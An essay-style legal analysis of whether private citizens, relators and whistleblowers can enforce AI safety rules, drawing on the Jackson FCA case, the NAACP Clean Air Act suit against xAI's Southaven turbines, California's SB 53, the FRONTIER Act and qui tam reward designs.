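Brook Jackson worked for about two weeks in 2020 at Ventavia, a company that ran three of the sites for Pfizer's COVID-19 vaccine trial. She reported what she believed were breaches of the trial's rules to her supervisor and then to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Ventavia fired her the same day she contacted the FDA. Her lawsuit alleged that Pfizer had given the FDA fabricated or manipulated data, and that the government would not otherwise have authorised and bought the vaccine.

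The government declined to take over the case but later joined it to have it dismissed. It argued that Jackson's claims had no merit, contradicted federal public-health policy and would burden the agencies with demands for documents. The district court dismissed the claims and the Fifth Circuit affirmed. Judge Don Willett (2026) wrote for the court that fraud claims under the Act "remain the Government's to control". Jackson also lost a separate claim that Ventavia had fired her in retaliation, because she had not alleged enough to show that the law protected her complaints or that Ventavia knew of any protected activity.

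The same court had already taken a broad view of the government's power in an April 2025 case described in Arnold & Porter's *The Dust Settles* (2025). It upheld a dismissal even though the relator objected to not having had an evidentiary hearing.

The government's power to dismiss helps relators as a group, because it is the best answer to the Take Care argument, but it can be very bad for a particular relator. *Jackson* suggests that the government could probably end an engineer's suit against a developer for faking a safety test to win a federal contract if the administration thought the suit would interfere with its AI policy. The dismissal in *Jackson* did leave the government free to bring the same claims itself later, but an administration that wanted the case gone would have no reason to do so.

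### The turbines at Southaven

xAI, now part of SpaceX, runs its chatbot Grok partly from a data centre called Colossus 2, just north of the Mississippi border in Memphis, Tennessee. Gas turbines at Southaven, on the Mississippi side, supply the power. The NAACP, a civil rights organisation, alleges that xAI and a subsidiary installed 27 of them between August and December 2025 without the permits that the Clean Air Act requires. The case is therefore about pollution law, and it would be much the same if the turbines powered a steelworks. It matters here because the government has used it to claim a general power to stop citizen suits.

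The plaintiffs say the harm is local and physical. Earthjustice, one of two legal organisations representing the NAACP, says in *Illegal Pollution from Data Center Power Plants Shouldn't Harm Our Communities* that the plant is half a mile from homes and a mile from an elementary school, and could emit more than 1,700 tons of nitrogen oxides, a main cause of smog, and 19 tons of formaldehyde a year. Bloomberg Government's *NAACP Asks Judge to Order Elon Musk's xAI to Shut Down* quotes the NAACP's claim that members living nearby are losing sleep, spending less time in their gardens and hosting family less often. These resemble the injuries the Supreme Court accepted in *Laidlaw*.

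xAI has a real defence on the facts. As Stan (2026), in *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*, reports, Mississippi's environmental regulator told the company in July 2025 that the turbines would not need permits. The regulator considered them mobile because each sat on a trailer, and temporary because each would stay for less than 12 months. The company also says that monitoring and expert modelling show no breach of air quality standards.

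The NAACP sent its *Notice of Intent to Sue for Violations of the Clean Air Act* (2026) on February 13 and sued on April 14, 60 days later. It asked the court to stop the turbines until xAI had permits and to impose penalties of up to $124,426 per day for each violation, payable to the treasury. In May it also asked for a preliminary injunction to shut off the turbines while the case continued.

### The government asks to end the case

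On June 15 the government applied to join the case as a plaintiff, alongside the NAACP, and to have the whole case dismissed. It did not propose any claim of its own. *The United States' Motion for Intervention and Dismissal* (U.S. Department of Justice, 2026) relied partly on a declaration from the chief AI officer of the Department of War (formerly the Defense Department). He stated that Grok was one of only three models suitable for critical operations on both secret and top-secret networks, and that it had helped US forces strike 2,000 targets within 96 hours in a recent operation. He warned that losing the power supply could severely affect the department's tools.

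The department told the court that it did not need to weigh any of this. It argued that the government may end a citizen suit for any reason, as a prosecutor may drop a charge. The military evidence made the request more sympathetic, but the legal argument would apply equally to a suit with no military connection, such as one over a paper mill.

That argument starts from the text of the Clean Air Act, which provides that the government "may intervene as a matter of right at any time" in a citizen suit. The department reasoned that someone who intervenes by right becomes a full party, and that under Rule 41 a plaintiff may drop a case without the judge's permission before the defendant files an answer, which xAI had not done. *Polansky* had applied Rule 41 to the FCA.

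The FCA, however, expressly lets the government "dismiss the action notwithstanding the objections" of the relator. The Clean Air Act has no such clause. The NAACP pointed to this difference, according to Greenberg Traurig's *DOJ Motion Raises Questions About Clean Air Act Citizen Suits*, and the argument is hard to rebut. In *Polansky*, the Court took the standard for dismissal from Rule 41, but the government's power to override the relator came from the FCA. Without such a clause, a plaintiff who withdraws from a lawsuit normally ends only its own claims. A relator's fraud claim originally belonged to the government, whereas the NAACP is suing over what it alleges xAI did to the NAACP's members.

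The department's better argument rests on the Act's structure. Congress made the government the main enforcer, required citizens to give it notice, and barred their suits if it was already "diligently prosecuting" the violation. In *Gwaltney*, the Supreme Court worried about citizens seeking penalties that the EPA had deliberately chosen not to seek. The department argued that courts should respect a considered decision to do nothing as much as a decision to settle for less.

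Harvard EELP's *Quick Takes*, from the university's environmental and energy law programme, doubts that a bar that applies when the government is prosecuting also applies when it refuses to prosecute. The bar may even support the opposite conclusion, because Congress specified that the government can block a citizen suit by enforcing the law. The Justice Department also quoted a footnote in *Laidlaw* about what the government can do if it opposes a citizen suit, but the footnote mentions only intervening to bring its views "to the attention of the court", which is far less than ending the case.

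Finally, the department argued that the court should read a power of dismissal into the Act to avoid finding it unconstitutional. It said that civil penalties paid to the treasury punish the defendant on the public's behalf, so letting private citizens pursue them over the executive's objection would raise serious doubts under Article II. It accepted that Congress can let people sue for compensation or for their jobs back, since those remedies are personal. It also distinguished the FCA, which has both a founding-era history and a dismissal clause. That distinction allowed the administration to defend relators in *Zafirov* while attacking citizen suits in Mississippi.

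xAI went further in its own motion to dismiss. It argued, according to Route Fifty's *Department of Justice sides with Elon Musk's xAI in Southaven lawsuit* (2026), that the citizen-suit provision is unconstitutional because only the executive branch can enforce federal law. Other companies had made this argument in two cases that the Supreme Court declined to hear in 2025.

### The October rulings

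After waiting all summer for an answer, the government asked Judge Debra M. Brown in September to let it intervene or else pause the proceedings so that it could appeal (Moltzen, 2026, *Trump Admin Backs Musk in Data Center Fight against NAACP*). It then went to the Fifth Circuit without a written ruling, arguing that the delay amounted to a refusal (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *xAI Tells Court Military Uses Grok for Targeting*). xAI filed a brief supporting the government's request to halt the case.

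On October 19 Brown allowed the government to join the case but refused to let it end the case on its own, according to The Dispute Index's *DOJ's xAI dismissal power rejected in NAACP pollution suit* (2026). The government responded within days by filing a claim against the NAACP itself. In that claim, it asks the court to declare that it can end the lawsuit, according to Moltzen's *Trump administration sues NAACP to kill pollution case against xAI* (2026). The claim raises the question Brown had just decided in a new form, and may be intended partly to set up an appeal.

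On October 30 Brown rejected xAI's motion too. She held that the NAACP could sue under the Act (Ireland, 2026, *Mississippi Court Rejects SpaceX's Bid to Toss Out Southaven Turbines Lawsuit*). She also held that the turbines were not exempt as mobile sources and that the state regulator's contrary view did not bind the court. She has not yet decided whether xAI broke the law.

On Article II, the judge reasoned that citizen plaintiffs sue in their own name and seek penalties that redress harm to themselves, so "they are not exercising the federal government's executive power" (quoted by Stan). According to Bot Mutiny's *xAI Loses Bid to Dismiss NAACP Turbine Lawsuit* (2026), she also rejected an argument based on the private nondelegation doctrine, which limits Congress's ability to give government power to private parties.

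Brown's answer depends on the ruling in *Laidlaw* that a fine paid to the treasury can redress a neighbour's injury. The government has reserved the right to argue on appeal that *Laidlaw* was wrong on this point. Even if the government won that argument, the request to shut off the turbines would be easier to defend than the request for fines, since clean air plainly benefits the people who breathe it.

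The answer also ties the Article II question to standing, because the more directly a violation harms the plaintiff, the less the plaintiff looks like a private prosecutor. The NAACP's members live near the turbines. But a group suing over a skipped safety test that had harmed nobody could not rely on Brown's reasoning, and unless the statute let the government dismiss the suit, the group could not point to government control either.

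### The Fifth Circuit's divided judges

In its October appeal, the government objected to being kept out of the case, so the order letting it in probably removed the main reason for that appeal. A party usually can't appeal a refusal to dismiss until the case ends. But the losing side can appeal a preliminary injunction ruling immediately, so an order to shut off the turbines could bring the constitutional question to the Fifth Circuit quickly.

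That court is closely divided on whether citizen suits violate Article II. In *Environment Texas Citizen Lobby v. ExxonMobil* (2024), another Clean Air Act citizen suit, eight judges joined an opinion warning that such suits could usurp the executive's role in prosecuting violations. Seven judges joined an opinion finding no Article II problem, because the Act sets clear limits on citizen plaintiffs, Congress wanted citizens to enforce it, and the United States supported that suit. The third reason does not apply in *NAACP v. xAI*, where the United States does not support the suit.

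## Proposals and laws that would let private parties enforce AI rules

Courts can decide whether private people may enforce an AI safety rule only after a legislature passes one that authorizes them to sue. The main proposals and laws so far leave enforcement to public officials.

### Who can enforce frontier AI rules

California's *SB 53*, signed in 2025, regulates "frontier" AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. Large developers must publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents. Each violation carries a penalty of up to $1 million, and only the state's attorney general can sue for it. Amendments had cut the maximum from $10 million, according to a California Assembly analysis. Employees can sue a developer for retaliating against them for reporting a violation or a catastrophic danger. They can recover legal fees if they win, but the suit covers only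 the retaliation.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) takes a similar approach. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records that the bill went to committee on July 23. The July text would let the US Attorney General seek a court order and a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, with each day counting as a separate violation. State attorneys general who had signed up to receive developers' incident reports could bring the same suits. They would normally have to notify the US Attorney General before suing, and a federal suit over the same violations would pause theirs. This is much like a Clean Water Act citizen suit, except that a state official sues instead of a citizen.

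Members of the public would have a smaller role. They could confidentially report a safety incident to the Commerce Department, but the department would have to review only developers' reports. The bill offers no reward for a report. It would give injured people one new claim, against the licensed organisations that check the largest developers' safety work, and a claimant would have to prove wilful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence.

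Neither SB 53 nor the July text of the FRONTIER Act contains a citizen-suit or qui tam clause. Representative Lori Trahan has since revised the FRONTIER Act, and two rival proposals have appeared. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares all three. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model, while the SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies. The comparison mentions no citizen-suit or qui tam clause, but a short news summary could easily omit one. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) proposes civil penalties under the SAFE AI Act but does not specify who could sue for them.

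Representative Zoe Lofgren's 2026 privacy bill in the U.S. House of Representatives has one section titled "Private rights of action" and another titled "Whistleblower enforcement". The second title suggests that whistleblowers might be able to enforce the law as well as report violations.

### A qui tam design from privacy law

The most detailed academic proposal for a qui tam action against technology companies also comes from privacy law. *Privacy Qui Tam* (Ormerod, 2022) begins with the shortage of public enforcement. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal privacy regulator, averages about ten privacy cases a year. It started six in 2021, and half of them accused a company of breaking its own privacy policy.

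Private suits have not filled the gap, and Ormerod blames three obstacles. Many companies' terms of service require users to take disputes to private arbitration individually, which is rarely worth the cost. Users who reach federal court must show a concrete injury, which is hard when the harm is a loss of privacy. They must then persuade the judge to let them sue as a class, and some judges refuse because identifying the class's members is too difficult.

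A relator could avoid all three obstacles. The claim belongs to the government, which never agreed to the terms of service. The relator relies on the government's injury for standing, as in *Stevens*, and does not need a class because the relator does not represent other users.

Ormerod would let an individual (the relator) sue for civil penalties in state or federal court. According to a review on Jotwell, a site where law professors discuss new scholarship, the government would have 60 days to take over the case. If it did, the relator would get a modest percentage of the recovery. If it declined, the relator would get a higher percentage of the profits the company had to give up, plus legal fees and costs. Ormerod warns that the statute must never suggest that this money compensates the relator for a personal injury, because the defendant could then ask what the injury was.

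Only part of this design helps with AI safety rules. Arbitration clauses and class certification get in the way of people who have their own claims, such as users whose conversations a chatbot company has sold. Nobody has their own claim over a skipped safety test, so the main obstacle there is standing. The design is least secure on standing because the Supreme Court has never held that the government can assign a purely sovereign injury.

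Ormerod also argues that an action brought for the public is a good fit for privacy because privacy is a collective good. Protection from a dangerous model is even more clearly collective, since nobody can opt out of the risk. That shared risk is a good reason for a legislature to act, but it does not show that a federal court can hear the case.

Ormerod's measure of recovery would also need to change. A company that sells data illegally makes money from the sale, but a developer that skips a test saves the cost of the test and perhaps gains a few weeks on its competitors. A court would struggle to value those weeks, so a fixed penalty would work better. Congress could also limit suits to people with non-public information, which would exclude plaintiffs like those who searched shop shelves for products marked with expired patent numbers.

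### Going to state court

A state could avoid the federal standing problem by creating its own qui tam action and having its own courts hear it. Article III does not bind state courts, and the Article II challenge concerns the President's powers, not a governor's. Myriam Gilles doubts that the federal government can assign a sovereign injury, but she and Gary Friedman argue in *The New Qui Tam* (2020) that states should let private people sue on the state's behalf over violations of workers' and consumers' rights, because arbitration clauses and limits on class actions have left workers and consumers unable to sue for themselves.

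California already has a similar law for workplaces, the Private Attorneys General Act. It lets an employee who has suffered a Labor Code violation sue for civil penalties on the state's behalf, after notifying the state labour agency. Under a 2024 reform, the state normally keeps 65 percent of the penalties and the affected employees share 35 percent. The California Supreme Court has called such a suit a type of qui tam action.

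If California put a rule about AI systems that schedule or discipline workers into the Labor Code, employees could probably enforce it under the Private Attorneys General Act. The Act may already cover AI developers' retaliation against whistleblowers, because SB 53's whistleblower protections are in the Labor Code. But employees could not use the Act to sue a developer for skipping a safety test, because SB 53's safety duties are in a different code and the Act requires a plaintiff who has personally suffered a violation.

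In a much more ambitious case, the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco on November 12, 2026, to block further development of the most advanced models. According to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026), the plaintiffs rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite statements by the companies' own leaders about the dangers.

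California's Unfair Competition Law has its own injury requirement. Until 2004, anyone could sue under it on behalf of the general public. Voters changed the law after some lawyers used it to demand settlements from small businesses over trivial violations. A private plaintiff must now have suffered an injury and "lost money or property" because of the practice.

The nonprofits' best argument probably comes from *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023). The California Supreme Court held that an organisation can meet the standing requirement by diverting staff time to counter a practice that threatens its mission, as long as the work is separate from the lawsuit. The US Supreme Court was stricter in *Clapper*, where it gave no weight to money the plaintiffs had spent to avoid a speculative harm. Under the California rule, a group that had spent months responding to the dangers of advanced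 AI might be able to sue. It would still have to prove that developing the models is unlawful or unfair, which is much harder.

Plaintiffs could more easily show unfair competition in a suit over a test that SB 53 required, because the Unfair Competition Law generally treats breaking another statute as unfair competition. The developer would reply that SB 53 leaves enforcement to the attorney general. Plaintiffs who won could get a court order and possibly the return of money they had lost, but no penalties, so the law gives an insider no financial reason to come forward.

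Congress could prevent states from adopting some of the AI rules that private parties might enforce. The July text of the FRONTIER Act would have barred states from imposing new duties on developers concerning transparency, audits or incident reports for catastrophic risks, though it preserved general laws that do not target AI developers. Hashim and colleagues report that none of the three current bills would override stronger state laws.

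### Suing after someone is harmed

Several federal proposals would let people sue once an AI system has injured them. Senator Marsha Blackburn's bill has sections on developers' liability for harm to a business or consumer and on a federal right to sue. The AI LEAD Act, another Senate bill, would also let private parties sue over harm. Trahan's CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties.

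These proposals largely avoid the standing problem because the plaintiff has been harmed. They could also encourage testing, since a developer that expects to pay for accidents has a reason to prevent them, and a jury could hold a skipped test against it. But the plaintiff can sue only after the accident. If a model helped someone cause a disaster, the damages could exceed everything the developer owns, so liability is weakest as a deterrent for the risks that frontier AI laws mainly address.

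### Paying informants without letting them sue

The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, a bill about smuggled AI chips, would create an agency reward programme. Informants would receive 10 to 30 percent of the penalties for violations of US export controls, but only the government could bring a case. Since the informant never becomes a plaintiff, neither standing nor Article II is an obstacle.

The weakness of a reward programme is that the informant can do nothing if the agency ignores the tip, even if the agency does so to protect a developer. A False Claims Act relator can continue the case alone unless the government asks a court to end it, as it did in *Jackson*.

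Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, recommend a reward programme for AI whistleblowers. They drew 30 cases at random from lists of notable whistleblowers kept by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, a whistleblower support group. The cases ran from 1978 to 2020 and covered 15 industries. For each case, they recorded 58 pieces of information from interviews and news reports, including the whistleblower's motive.

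At least 90 percent of the whistleblowers worked for the organisation they reported, and at least 87 percent seemed to have a moral motive. Money was part of the motive in 27 percent of cases, even though rewards were rarely available. Between 57 and 67 percent suffered retaliation, and between 43 and 57 percent damaged their career prospects. Beri and Baker conclude that an AI programme should protect informants, let them stay anonymous and pay them a share of the penalty, perhaps 10 to 30 percent.

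The sample cannot show how many more people would come forward if they were paid, because it includes only people who spoke up, mostly those who became well known for it, and has no comparison group of employees who knew something and kept quiet. Beri and Baker acknowledge both problems and tried to collect information on colleagues who had stayed silent, but it was too sparse to publish. The sample is also small. Even if it were representative of all whistleblowers, 8 cases out of 30 would be consistent with a true share of about 14 to 44 percent.

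The case for rewards therefore depends more on other evidence, such as the long record of the False Claims Act. Beri and Baker also cite the Securities and Exchange Commission's reward programme, which they credit with more than $4 billion in penalties between 2010 and 2023. The 30 cases are more useful for showing what informants risk, and why someone who speaks out for moral reasons may still need money to deal with the consequences.

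### What the skipped test would pay

If the developer that skipped the safety test pays the full $1 million penalty and the engineer who reported it receives 25 percent, the engineer gets $250,000. The engineer in the earlier example of a vendor overcharging a federal agency stood to receive at least $4.65 million.

The engineer has to decide whether to report before knowing if the case will succeed. If there is a 40 percent chance of a penalty and a lawyer takes a third of the reward, the expected payment is about $67,000. If there is also a 50 percent chance that reporting will damage the engineer's career, the expected payment covers the expected loss only if the damage would cost less than about $133,000. A well-paid AI engineer could lose more than that in a year without work.

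How the law counts violations matters far more than the exact percentage. If each day were a separate violation, as in the July text of the FRONTIER Act, a test that was 30 days late could cost the developer up to $30 million, and the engineer's share would be $7.5 million. But courts often impose much less than the maximum. In *Laidlaw*, the court imposed a total penalty of only $405,800 for hundreds of violations.

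Copying an existing programme could also go wrong. The Securities and Exchange Commission pays rewards only when the penalties exceed $1 million. Under the same rule, an informant who exposed a single violation of SB 53 would get nothing, because the law caps the penalty for each violation at $1 million.

Developers hire outside evaluators to test their models, and these evaluators are among the people most likely to know about a rigged test. But California's legislators removed contractors from SB 53's whistleblower protections. AIWI, an organisation that supports AI whistleblowers, finds that the proposed federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act could also leave contracted evaluators unprotected. A reward of $250,000 may not persuade an evaluator to report a developer if their next contract depends on the same few companies.

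### The dispute over private enforcement

The Progressive Policy Institute, a think tank associated with centrist Democrats, objects that private enforcement lets people who have suffered no injury sue, enriches lawyers and produces inconsistent rulings. Supporters reply that there are too few public enforcers and that many violations stay hidden unless an insider reveals them.

The objection to letting uninjured people sue is weaker for safety rules than for most other rules. Required tests are meant to find dangers before anyone is injured, so a law that lets only injured people sue loses much of their benefit.

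The worry about lawyers suing for profit is better founded. They did so in the false-marking suits and in California before 2004, where anyone could sue over an easily spotted violation and the government had little control. The False Claims Act's protections, such as sealed complaints and the government's power to dismiss, would be worth copying, though they would not stop every bad suit.

When a statute uses a term as vague as "acceptable" risk, one judge might find a developer's testing adequate while another finds the same testing illegal. Judges could much more easily decide whether a company ran a test at all. Congress could also reduce inconsistent rulings by sending every private case to one court, as the July text of the FRONTIER Act does with challenges to emergency orders.

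The supporters' argument that enforcers are scarce is weaker for frontier AI than for privacy or water pollution. Many thousands of facilities hold Clean Water Act discharge permits, but very few companies are large enough to face the strictest duties in the July text of the FRONTIER Act. Those duties would apply only to developers that had earned more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI over three years. A small agency could monitor all of them if it had the staff and was willing to.

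The point about hidden violations is much stronger. An agency can see that a developer has published no test results, but it may have no way to know that published results are false unless an insider reports it. A reward programme can pay for that information without giving the insider a right to sue. The right to sue becomes valuable when the agency has the evidence and still refuses to act.
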